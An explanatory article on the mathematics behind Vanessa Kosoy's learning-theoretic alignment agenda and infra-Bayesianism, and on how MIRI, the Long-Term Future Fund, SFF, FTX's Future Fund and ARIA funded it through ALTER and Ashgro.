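# How the infra-Bayesian learning-theoretic alignment agenda was funded

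## What the agenda studies and what it needs money for

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, precise enough to prove whether a given AI design is aligned. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician based in Israel, first described the programme in 2018 and still leads it. Its best-known part is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents whose models of the world are all incomplete, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. The programme needs money mainly to pay the salaries of a few mathematicians. That money has come from a US nonprofit, several grantmakers and, since 2024, the UK government, often so indirectly that a casual reader of the grant lists could count some of it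 twice and miss some of it.

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the learning-theoretic agenda, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Kosoy (2023) objected to this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and set out five problems for the wider programme. Real agents have limited computing power. They need guarantees about the particular world they are in, whereas Bayesian theory guarantees only good average performance across many possible worlds. They may care about things they cannot observe, and they are themselves part of the world they model. Finally, a theory should provide a way to identify which systems are agents and what those agents want. Infra-Bayesianism began as an answer to one difficulty with guarantees about a particular world.

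### Why a Bayesian learner needs the truth on its list

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of how the environment behaves, and gives each one a weight, its prior probability. The learner updates these weights as it makes observations. If the true environment is on the list with any weight above zero, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions converge on what actually happens, at least along the course of action it follows. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. The theorem gives no such guarantee if the true environment is not on the list.

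In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb uses a coin to show how much this can matter. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, and so predicts heads with probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* flips. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at one half, which misses the pattern but does no great harm. The errors are worse if each run is twice as long as the last (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on). After the four heads, the learner has seen five heads in seven flips and gives another head a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are tails. At the end of every later run, the learner again gives a probability near two thirds to the side that has just come up, right before a longer run of the other side. More data never corrects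 this, because no fixed bias resembles the sequence.

Real environments are too complex to be among a learner's hypotheses. A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the learner, but the world contains the learner's own hardware and often other agents at least as capable. If Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the computation never ends. Kosoy told Daniel Filan, in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since they give no weight to hypotheses too complex for them to handle.

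One reader of Gelb's essay questioned the step from complexity to failure. In the reader's example, a learner must work out which of two rules is labeling networks of points. One rule gives the size of a network's largest fully connected group, and the other gives the size of its largest group with no connections. No known efficient method computes either number in general, but the learner can tell the rules apart by submitting a fully connected network of *n* points, which the first rule labels *n* and the second labels 1. So a learner can identify a hypothesis that it could never simulate. Someone replied in the same discussion that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people could write down, that a machine could feasibly learn, and that contained an exact description of the universe. That seems right for open-ended settings, but it doesn't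 settle how much a learner loses when its list of hypotheses only comes close to the truth, as with the alternating coin.

Learning theory's standard remedy is the agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and requires only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) reviews where this approach works. In reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it sees next, agnostic learning usually requires an infeasible amount of data, except in very simple problems. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to fill this gap.

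### Hypotheses as sets, and the worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in its basic form, is a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them. Such a set is a partial description of the world. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the rest may be anything, including a pattern that no computer could generate. The set of all distributions that agree on the zeros represents only that knowledge. A Bayesian who averaged over the set would also get definite forecasts for the other bits. Economists and statisticians have long used sets of this kind under the name imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel generalised the idea and connected it to reinforcement learning.

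Kosoy and Pathak state the decision rule for a bandit problem, a simple model of repeated choice named after the slot machine. On each round the learner picks an arm *x*. An adversary then picks any distribution *P* from the set *h*(*x*) that the true hypothesis *h* allows for that arm, chance draws an outcome *y* from *P*, and the learner collects a reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The value of an arm is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution, and the value of the hypothesis is the value of its best arm:

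$$V_h = \max_{x}\;\min_{P \in h(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing the true hypothesis at the start. Over *T* rounds, with *V*\* for the value of the true hypothesis, it is

$$R_T = T\,V^{*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right]$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) first describes ordinary bandit theory, which compares the learner with the arm that has the highest average reward. It then compares the learner instead with the lower total that a fully informed player could guarantee against the adversary. A learner succeeds if its regret, the total shortfall from this benchmark, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If regret is of order √*T*, the total after 10,000 rounds is around 100, or 0.01 a round, ignoring constants.

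Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and arm B gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.9. A Bayesian who treats every value in that range as equally likely expects (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65 from B and picks it. An agent using the worst-case rule values B at 0.4 and A at 0.5, so it picks A.

Over 1,000 rounds, A pays about 500 whatever the truth about B, while a player who stuck to B could expect anything from 400 to 900. Choosing A means giving up whatever more B would have paid, which is 150 if the Bayesian's estimate was right and 400 if B's probability was really 0.9. None of that money counts as regret under the definition above, because *V*\* is 0.5 and A meets it exactly. A theorem that bounds this sort of regret therefore gives a guarantee about the worst case, but doesn't guarantee that the player will earn more when B is better.

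A learner following this rule can still move from A to B. Suppose it has two hypotheses about B, the wide range from 0.4 to 0.9 and a narrow one from 0.7 to 0.9. Kosoy and Pathak's simplest algorithm assumes the most favourable hypothesis holds, but plans for the worst case within it. It plays one arm for a block of rounds, checks whether the average outcome fits its current set, and widens the set only if the average falls outside. A learner built on the same principle would try B first, valuing it at 0.7, stay with B as long as the results fit the narrow range, and switch to A if they did not.

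Caution gains little in this example, because a bad B loses only a tenth of a reward per round and a Bayesian watching the results would soon abandon it. The case for caution is stronger where one mistake is ruinous. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for small one-step problems, and tests it on a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm also carried a chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially put the figure at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65% and a median regret of about 610, measured as usual against the best policy for the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4% and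 a median regret of 9.6.

But a Bayesian agent with the right prior got the same 4% and 9.6. And when only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a well-calibrated Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution protects it against a wrong prior, but can lead to much higher regret than a Bayesian agent with the right prior would have. Aryal and colleagues also ran a bandit experiment with probability ranges much like those in the A and B example, but it provides weaker evidence. They gave the Bayesian agents priors concentrated on single corners of the allowed range, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as the infra-Bayesian agent.

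Gelb's best case for the theory involves an opponent, Omega, who can predict the learner, Bob. Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and for each question the two answers are equally likely. Bob can decline, or bet and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. If Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that betting doesn't affect the truth, he expects to gain five cents and bets. But Omega predicts Bob's answers and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian makes no assumption about how Omega chooses, finds that every bet has a negative expected gain in the worst case, and declines.

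Plain sets of distributions are enough for all of this, but they fail when an agent has to revise its beliefs midway. An agent that simply updates every distribution in the set may abandon a plan it was right to make at the start. Kosoy and Appel fix this by attaching a scale and an offset to each distribution. The offset is a constant that records the value in futures the observations have ruled out. They call the resulting objects infradistributions.

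### From theorems to an aligned machine

Kosoy thinks mathematics could make AI safe in the way it makes cryptographic protocols secure. A proof shows that a protocol is secure under stated assumptions, and the remaining worry is whether the assumptions hold. A finished theory of agents would allow the same kind of proof for an AI design. Kosoy sketches an AI protocol called Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI works out which of the computations running in that universe are agents. It identifies its user among them, for instance by the tight causal loop between user and machine just after the machine starts running. It infers what the user values, then chooses the course of action that best serves those values across all the hypotheses. Every step depends on unfinished theory, and in 2023 Kosoy described the whole protocol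 as informal.

The proved results are a long way from that. Kosoy and Pathak's theorem, from October 2026, gives an efficient learner for bandits whose sets have a simple linear form. They also show that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, which puts them among problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. They call their work a small step. These bandits have no lasting states, no irreversible events and no user whose values must be inferred. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, but that most of the work still lay ahead and it was much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. She told Will Petillo in an interview that AI posing a risk to human existence was probably still multiple decades away. A funder who expects that risk sooner has to value the theory less, because there would be less time to finish it.

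Outsiders also have little evidence by which to judge the agenda in the meantime. No benchmark measures this kind of progress, and how any one theorem bears on alignment depends on parts of the programme that do not exist yet. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), meant both for people who want to understand the agenda and for those who want to contribute, gives an idea of the background required. It includes technical papers on regret bounds, representation learning and decision theory. The Shallow Review, a 2025 survey of AI safety research, counted six papers under the agenda. That is a respectable number for so small a group, but a grantmaker would struggle to judge their value without a learning theorist's help. Critics of the theory also doubt that useful partial hypotheses would be any easier to write down than complete ones.

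### The people and the costs

Three people have done most of the paid work. Kosoy spent more than 15 years in software, much of it on computer vision, and began alignment research in her free time. According to her profile on the forum LessWrong, she is now a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, and her work on the agenda is her doctoral research. Alexander Appel, who writes as "Diffractor", co-wrote the original infra-Bayesian posts with her and presented a paper at COLT, a learning theory conference, in 2025. Gergely Szucs worked on the agenda alongside Appel until 2025, when he left to pursue interests outside mathematics and AI.

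Kosoy gives the clearest public figure for costs in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal on the funding platform Manifund. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She gives no breakdown, so the share spent on pay is not public. She was seeking money to employ a third researcher for about a year, and listed salary, employment costs, administrative overhead and conference travel, but not computing. Kairos and the SPAR mentoring programme funded Aryal and colleagues' work turning the theory into running code.

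The group needs money for administration because it spans two countries. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit led by David Manheim, employs Kosoy. The donation page of the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* lists Appel and Szucs as employees of a US project under Ashgro, with Kosoy managing the research and Manheim the operations. Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for projects without charitable status.

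Given these costs, more money means more mathematicians, but researchers disagreed about whether that would help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that long worked on mathematical alignment theory, had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy answered in 2023 that her agenda was an exception because it had a variety of well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel, and said she planned to put considerable effort into recruiting more researchers.

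### Four kinds of money

An account of this work's funding has to separate four kinds of money, because each gives different evidence about who backed the agenda and how firmly.

According to Kosoy's Manifund proposal, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund that makes mostly small grants, paid her directly rather than paying CORAL as a group. Grants like these kept the agenda's founder at work, but they are weaker evidence than grants to CORAL would be that a funder wanted to build up a team around her.

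Earmarked money is money that a funder gave to an organisation for the agenda by name, and all of it counts towards the agenda's funding. The EA Forum's reference entry on ALTER, *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, records $316,900 from the 2023 Lightspeed Grants round "directed to Learning Theoretic AI".

General support to a host organisation is harder to attribute to the agenda. The same entry lists $423,000 to ALTER, with no stated purpose, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. ALTER also works on AI policy, biosecurity and salt iodisation in Israel, so an unrestricted grant may have helped Kosoy's research a great deal or hardly at all. Without a published split, the agenda's share is unknown, and counting the full sum would be wrong. Grants that ALTER may spend only on other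 work do not count towards the agenda's funding. ALTER (2025) thanked Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and two SFF grantors for new grants, all restricted to AI policy.

The last kind of money arrived indirectly, through at least one intermediary. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, had its contract with Ashgro, and ALTER said it was a subcontractor that employed Kosoy and provided a little of Manheim's time. Adding Ashgro's receipts to ALTER's would count the same money twice, so indirect money should be counted once, under the funder that first paid it. The ARIA money was also for Kosoy's research, so it should be labelled as both research funding and indirect funding. Some of it went outside the agenda, because ALTER treated its income from the ARIA work as unrestricted and could spend it on unrelated projects.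 By the middle of 2026, ALTER (2026) described Kosoy's work as separately funded, with her salary still passing through ALTER's books, so her employment there isn't evidence that ALTER's donors paid for her work.

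## 2015 to 2023: MIRI support and Long-Term Future Fund grants to one researcher

Kosoy's first pay for alignment research came from MIRI. She told Petillo that she began by posting her own ideas on LessWrong, was then invited to workshops, and that MIRI eventually offered to pay her because it liked her work. MIRI has described the position it gave her in reasonable detail, but has not published how much it paid her.

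### A paid associate outside the staff

Before 2015, MIRI's research associates were mostly unpaid collaborators. In *2015 in Review* (2016), Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote that MIRI made the role a paid one after its 2015 summer fundraiser, which raised $632,011. The paid role was for researchers at other institutions who spent "significant amounts of time" on MIRI's projects. Bourgon named Kosoy among seven associates who had made significant contributions but did not say when each started. Her pay probably began no earlier than the second half of 2015.

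Associates had a looser tie to MIRI than its staff did. Research fellows had permanent full-time jobs, and assistant research fellows had fixed terms of one or two years. Kosoy described her own position in a LessWrong disclosure, saying that she received funding from MIRI but was not an employee and had no access to its internal operations or secrets. It is not public whether MIRI paid her a contractor's fee or a stipend.

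MIRI's *Our Team* page lists Kosoy separately from the full-time researchers, with an outside job as an algorithm engineer at Epicycle Technologies. The job listing was probably out of date when the page was last edited, since the page names Bourgon as chief executive, who took that post in 2023, and Kosoy was working on alignment full time by 2022. But the listing fits what she told Petillo about the earlier years, when MIRI's money let her do more research and less of everything else.

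MIRI supported Kosoy for years, but the size of that support is unknown. Its reviews of 2015 and 2016 give no figure for her pay. The only sum they list for an associate is $36,750 for Ramana Kumar, and MIRI only administered that money, which was a Future of Life Institute grant for a particular project. MIRI raised $1,584,109 in 2015 and $2,285,200 in 2016, including $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, but Kosoy's share can't be worked out from these totals because they also had to cover staff researchers, offices and many workshops.

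### Independent work, published openly

Kosoy and MIRI's own theorists at first both worked on logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner lacks the time to check. MIRI's main answer was logical induction, developed by its researcher Scott Garrabrant, which treats probabilities like prices in a market that no trader can reliably exploit. MIRI's *2016 in Review* (2017) describes Kosoy's answer as "an independent line of research". She started from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need.

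Her paper from this period defines "optimal polynomial-time estimators", which are roughly the best guesses a fast program can make about something too slow to compute. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a 600-digit product of two large primes. But a fast program can still estimate about a one-in-four chance that the smaller factor ends in 3, because large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. An estimator is optimal if no other fast program has an appreciably lower average squared error. MIRI valued the work enough to include a paper by Kosoy among the five recent results it sent to Open Philanthropy for assessment in 2016.

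Kosoy's work diverged further from MIRI's in 2018. That summer she published the learning-theoretic agenda, her own approach to a theory of agents. In November, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would keep results private unless it had a reason to release them. Kosoy continued to post nearly everything on the Alignment Forum, a public discussion site for alignment researchers.

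She later criticised MIRI's secrecy. She was most concerned by a report that some projects were so secret that staff had to go through an executive even to learn that they existed. She accepted that some technical work might need protection, but wanted much more openness about management and high-level plans, and thought MIRI was too confident that it could manage without outside critics. Her own openness was also useful for fundraising, because a grantmaker could ask any competent mathematician to read her results. Grantmakers could not do this with much of MIRI's in-house research after 2018.

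*Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, was an early product of the agenda, and MIRI still featured it on its home page in January 2021. Many guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. In a world with traps, a learner that tries everything once may make an irreversible mistake before it has learned anything. Kosoy's learner acts alone when it has enough evidence that an action is safe, and otherwise lets an advisor act and learns from the result. Kosoy assumed that the advisor avoids traps and has at least some chance of choosing the best action, and proved that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero as it plans over longer periods. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and it assumes that the true environment is among those hypotheses.

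Kosoy and Appel tried to drop that last assumption in the infra-Bayesian posts they began publishing in August 2020. In a second interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, recorded in 2022, Kosoy said that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule for updating beliefs, in different mathematical terms. She counted among her and Appel's own contributions the link to regret bounds and the treatment of problems with a predictor such as Omega, where their agents behaved much as recommended by functional decision theory, the approach MIRI favoured.

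### The fund manager who relied on references

In November 2020, about three months after the first of these posts, the LTFF gave Kosoy $100,000 for independent research on the agenda. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report describes the purpose as a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment. Hers was the largest of the ten grants in the regular round, which totaled about $355,000. The next largest was for up to $55,000. The fund did not publish a budget for Kosoy's grant or the period it had to cover.

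Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant for the fund and also ran LessWrong, said he had not had the chance to understand the agenda fully and had relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, gave strongly positive ones, as did a few independent researchers. Not all of them thought the agenda was the most promising direction in alignment, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should have the money to do more. Habryka was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round. He had always found it hard to find technical researchers he wanted to fund, and her work seemed to him to "strike right at the heart of the core problems".

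References like these are good evidence about a researcher. People who have worked through her proofs, or argued with her over several years, know whether she is careful and makes progress, which a fund manager can't easily learn from an application. References are weaker evidence about the theory, since even an expert could not yet tell how far its theorems would help with alignment. "Worth pursuing" is also a fairly low bar, because a referee could say it in good faith about five rival agendas while expecting four to fail.

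Several favourable references may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If one favourable opinion from an independent expert doubles the odds that an agenda deserves funding, four such opinions would multiply the odds by sixteen. Four from people who had formed their views together might do little more than double them. Alignment theory was a small field. MIRI was already paying Kosoy, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI was a MIRI research associate too. Habryka didn't name his referees, so Armstrong may not have been one of them, but MIRI and FHI were less independent of each other than two unconnected mathematics departments would have been. But anyone outside this circle would probably have needed months to catch up with the work.

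Habryka had to rely on other people's judgment of where the agenda might lead, but he had some direct evidence of how Kosoy reasoned. He knew her research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour and on quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the best. He had also read many of her critiques of other people's work, including reviews of LessWrong posts that he called excellent.

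The fund often relied on references. In the same round, Habryka gave weight to references from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute for an economist's study of forecasting, and his colleague Asya Bergal showed several safety researchers a proposal for monitoring AI agents. This seems reasonable for a $100,000 grant to a person with a long public record, but it would be a weak basis for a much larger commitment.

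Kosoy told Petillo that support from the LTFF enabled her to work full time. That support must have been the 2020 grant, because Filan introduced her in 2022, before the fund's second grant, as already working full time on alignment.

### Physicalism, and the trouble with reading it

In late 2021 Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that contains it. An ordinary learning agent's hypotheses predict its own observations, so it can't use the laws of physics without extra rules that translate particles into, say, camera pixels. Those rules are very complicated and distort the agent's sense of which explanations are simple. Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. A physicist would immediately dismiss the hypothesis that physics changes whenever every pixel is black, but to the AI it is hardly more complex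 than the hypothesis that physics stays the same. A physicalist agent's hypotheses instead describe the universe from the outside, together with the results of computations. The agent looks for its own program in that universe to work out what it should expect to see. It treats a program as running there if the universe would look different had the program produced a different output.

Under the theory, an agent can want more programs to run but can never want one to stop, which Kosoy called the theory's "weirdest and most controversial" feature. The agent can never rule out that a given program is running at some finer level of detail than it has considered. Because it plans for the worst case, it has to assume that any program it would like to prevent is running anyway. If some computation amounted to a person suffering, such an agent could not prefer a universe without it. Kosoy told Filan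 that she and Appel had speculations about how to think about this but no good understanding of it. They had also not yet proved any loss bounds, which would show that a physicalist agent learns to act well, though she thought some very simple ones were within reach.

Kosoy also used physicalism as the basis for PreDCA, an early version of the alignment protocol she now calls Physicalist Superimitation. In 2022 she wrote that her plan did not have "an amazing probability of success". Besides a shortage of time, her biggest concern was that somebody would bungle the implementation even if the theory were finished.

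In June 2022 another funder, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, granted £9,600 to Lukas Holter Melgaard for a three-month project to summarise infra-Bayesianism. The fund aims to reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale, especially from advanced AI, and has supported much research on how AI systems might cooperate or come into conflict. It gave no public reasons for this grant, but paying £3,200 a month for a summary suggests that interested people could not easily get what they needed from the original posts.

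Filan told Kosoy that many people seemed to be putting off reading the posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. Kosoy wrote that "everything of substance that I write is notoriously difficult for readers to understand". She had decided to write full posts almost only when she had substantial new mathematics, partly because she thought the field had too much philosophising. She argued that readers who could not follow her informal reasoning could at least check the definitions and proofs, though she admitted that few did.

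Kosoy asks for people who have proved difficult original theorems and who know topology and functional analysis in *Agent Foundations*, a recruitment page from MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. She also sets mathematical problems for applicants, and the page directs them to *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*.

Some outsiders did learn enough to use the theory. In October 2023 the Center on Long-Term Risk paid Paul Rapoport $9,000 for research that he wrote up as "Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes". This grant and Melgaard's show outside interest in infra-Bayesianism, but neither funded Kosoy's own research.

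### A two-year salary

The LTFF gave Kosoy another $100,000 in January 2023. It described this grant as a two-year salary, which is $50,000 a year. The 2020 grant had no stated period, so any yearly figure for it is a guess. If it had to last until the second grant, about 26 months later, it came to roughly $46,000 a year.

The $50,000 is the minimum funding behind Kosoy's work in those two years, and her income may have been well above it. She named both MIRI and the LTFF as supporters on her LessWrong profile, and MIRI's contribution would be additional. It is not public whether the $100,000 had to cover taxes and other employment costs, so her take-home pay from the grant is also unknown.

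Even if spent entirely on research, $50,000 a year could pay one mathematician a modest salary, leaving nothing for Appel.

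## 2021 to 2023: the Israeli nonprofit ALTER and the loss of its FTX grant

MIRI and the LTFF paid Kosoy personally, which gave her no easy way to employ anyone else. To take on a second mathematician, she needed an employer that could sign a contract, pay tax and social insurance, keep accounts and answer to the funder if the hire went badly. From 2022, ALTER, the nonprofit that David Manheim founded in Israel, could do this. MIRI was another possible employer, but ALTER was in Kosoy's own country and she sat on its board. When ALTER advertised its first job for the agenda in April 2022, one reader mistook it for a vacancy at MIRI.

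### A nonprofit with several causes

Manheim started work on ALTER in 2021 and incorporated it in March 2022. ALTER was a spin-off of Effective Altruism Israel, the local branch of a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with money or a career. In *ALTER Israel mid-year 2022 update*, Manheim (2022) said he wanted to build up academic and policy work in Israel on catastrophic risks.

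Kosoy's agenda was one of several ALTER projects. In late 2022 ALTER held a conference at the Technion to interest Israeli academics in AI safety. The speakers included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. ALTER found Ram Rachum through the conference and then funded him to study deception and cooperation among AI agents. It also encouraged Israel to take part in the Biological Weapons Convention, which Israel has not joined.

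ALTER's campaign for iodised salt was its project furthest from learning theory. Israel doesn't require salt producers to add iodine, and ALTER estimated that the resulting deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born there by four points. Adding iodine costs about two cents per child per year, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX’s implosion is costing Israel’s effective altruism movement*. A donor could consider the campaign an excellent use of money without having heard of Kosoy.

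Kosoy had joined ALTER's board by April 2022. By the end of 2023 the board had eight members, including Ezra Hausdorff, the chief executive of Effective Altruism Israel. Manheim ran the organisation, while Kosoy decided which problems a researcher on her agenda could usefully work on. She therefore had a strong interest in how ALTER spent part of its money. Her income in these years seems to have come from MIRI and the LTFF rather than ALTER, which would have made the conflict of interest less serious. How the board handled decisions about her agenda is not public.

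### What the first grants were for

ALTER's first money came from EA Funds, which runs both the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The Infrastructure Fund paid some of the start-up costs, and the LTFF gave Manheim a grant for his salary and further costs over the first six months. EA Funds gave over $150,000 in total, according to the EA Forum entry. Manheim mentioned no spending on the agenda from these grants, so they helped Kosoy only by creating an organisation that could later hire for her.

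The largest early grant was $400,000 from Jaan Tallinn for "General support of ALTER", made in the first 2022 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2022). It was the eighth largest of the 32 grants listed. (A later grant of $23,000 makes up the rest of the $423,000 in the EA Forum entry.) Five recommenders estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn set each recommender's weight. SFF designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. One enthusiastic recommender might therefore account for much of ALTER's $400,000, but nothing published shows whether that person cared about Kosoy's mathematics, biosecurity or Manheim himself.

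Manheim planned to spend the SFF money on more conferences and keep some in reserve for promising opportunities. He expected it to last through 2024 and perhaps longer, depending on whether ALTER funded more AI safety research. Some of the money could have gone to the learning-theoretic agenda, but the plan did not commit any to it.

The remaining early money came from the Future Fund, a grantmaker within the FTX Foundation. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and its executives supplied most of the foundation's money. The Future Fund made two awards to ALTER. One was a $320,000 grant to ALTER as a whole, with an initial focus on drawing academics into AI safety and on policy to reduce biological risks. Manheim expected it to cover most of ALTER's operations for 18 months, and it is the only one of the two listed in the EA Forum entry. The other was $200,000 to pay a mathematician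 to work with Kosoy on the learning-theoretic agenda for 18 months to three years.

That second award was a regrant, meaning the fund had delegated the choice to an individual. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's regranting program*, explained that independent part-time grantmakers would each get a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. The first group had 21 grantmakers. They announced the programme on 28 February 2022, and by 19 April Kosoy was advertising a job on the basis of its funding. The fund's description of the award did not name the regrantor. The award was twice the size of either of the LTFF's grants to Kosoy, but it shows only that one regrantor liked the agenda, which is weaker evidence than a decision by the Future Fund's own staff to back it.

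| Early award to ALTER | Amount | Purpose | Share tied to the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds, several grants | Over $150,000 | Start-up costs and Manheim's first salary | None identified |
| SFF, first half of 2022 | $400,000 | General support | Unknown |
| FTX Future Fund, main grant | $320,000 | Operations, conferences, regrants and policy | Unknown, and ALTER returned most of the money |
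| FTX Future Fund, regrant | $200,000 | Salary for a mathematician working with Kosoy | All of the award, though the amount ALTER received is unclear |

These awards total about $1.07 million. The $200,000 regrant, a little under a fifth of the total, was the only part that a funder had clearly set aside for the agenda.

### Hiring Vadim Weinstein

In *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, Kosoy (2022) asked for someone who had already proved non-trivial original theorems. A doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science was typical but not essential. The researcher could live almost anywhere and work on one of about ten open problems, or on a new one they proposed if Kosoy thought it important enough. She expected the researcher to produce results "with minimal or no guidance".

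The salary was between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, depending on the candidate's record. This range was based on what American academics earn at all ranks. Before any employment costs, $200,000 would have covered 40 months at the lowest salary and 13 at the highest. The Future Fund's estimate of 18 months to three years implies a salary between about $67,000 and $133,000.

Someone who asked about the ideal candidate was pointed to Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, two of the best-known theorists in the field. Another reader objected that both probably already earned around $200,000 and had tenure and excellent graduate students. A master's student with a good mathematical background asked whether to apply and was told that ALTER wanted people who could already contribute at a very high level. The job therefore suited a fairly narrow group of people who were good enough to work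 alone on an unfamiliar theory but would not be giving up a permanent post.

By June ALTER had made an offer, and it hired the mathematician Vadim Weinstein. He was Kosoy's first full-time colleague employed by an organisation she helped to govern.

### November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November 2022, after a rush of withdrawals exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion. Bankman-Fried had been worth $24 billion earlier that year, according to *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022), and almost all of it was gone. The Future Fund had hoped to give away as much as $1 billion in 2022. The bankruptcy ended that plan and also put in doubt money that charities had already received, according to *Collapse of crypto exchange FTX endangers founder’s philanthropic gifts* (The Times of Israel, 2022).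 US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate try to recover some earlier payments, including donations, to repay creditors.

ALTER stopped using its main FTX grant and moved the money into a separate account. Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy in December that he expected to have to return it and was already treating it as a loss. He said ALTER would not use money that might otherwise compensate the people FTX had defrauded. The grant was about as large as ALTER's annual budget. He said losing it would not close the organisation, but ALTER had stopped several things it was doing or planning.

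Because ALTER had taken money from FTX, its Israeli bank then barred it from receiving any money from international organisations. This blocked grants that had no connection with FTX. ALTER had still not received them by January 2023, and was considering a loan from Effective Altruism Israel in the meantime. It did not say which grants were blocked. Even if they all arrived, ALTER now expected its money to last until the end of 2023, a year less than before.

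The block lasted for months, but ALTER had largely resolved the banking problem by June 2023. In December it announced a settlement with the FTX debtors, the bankrupt companies trying to recover assets for creditors. ALTER returned everything it had not spent. The settlement excluded roughly a third of the initial grant, which ALTER had spent or committed before the bankruptcy. If "initial grant" means the $320,000, ALTER kept about $107,000 and returned about $213,000.

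Other charities had to find new money to settle with the FTX estate. GiveWell, which recommends charities and directs donations to them, had sent $1.5 million of FTX money to its top charities six months before the collapse. It agreed to repay half, minus costs, and in May 2024 sent the estate $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds. ALTER could settle more easily because the money it owed was still in its account.

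ALTER's grant was also small compared with most of what the debtors pursued. They started with the largest of over 1,200 listed donations. According to a passage quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, they collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, an average of up to $1.4 million each. Their lawyers concluded that the smallest donations were not worth the cost of recovery. It is impossible to tell whether they would have counted $213,000 among these, but Manheim had said before any settlement that he did not want to use the money.

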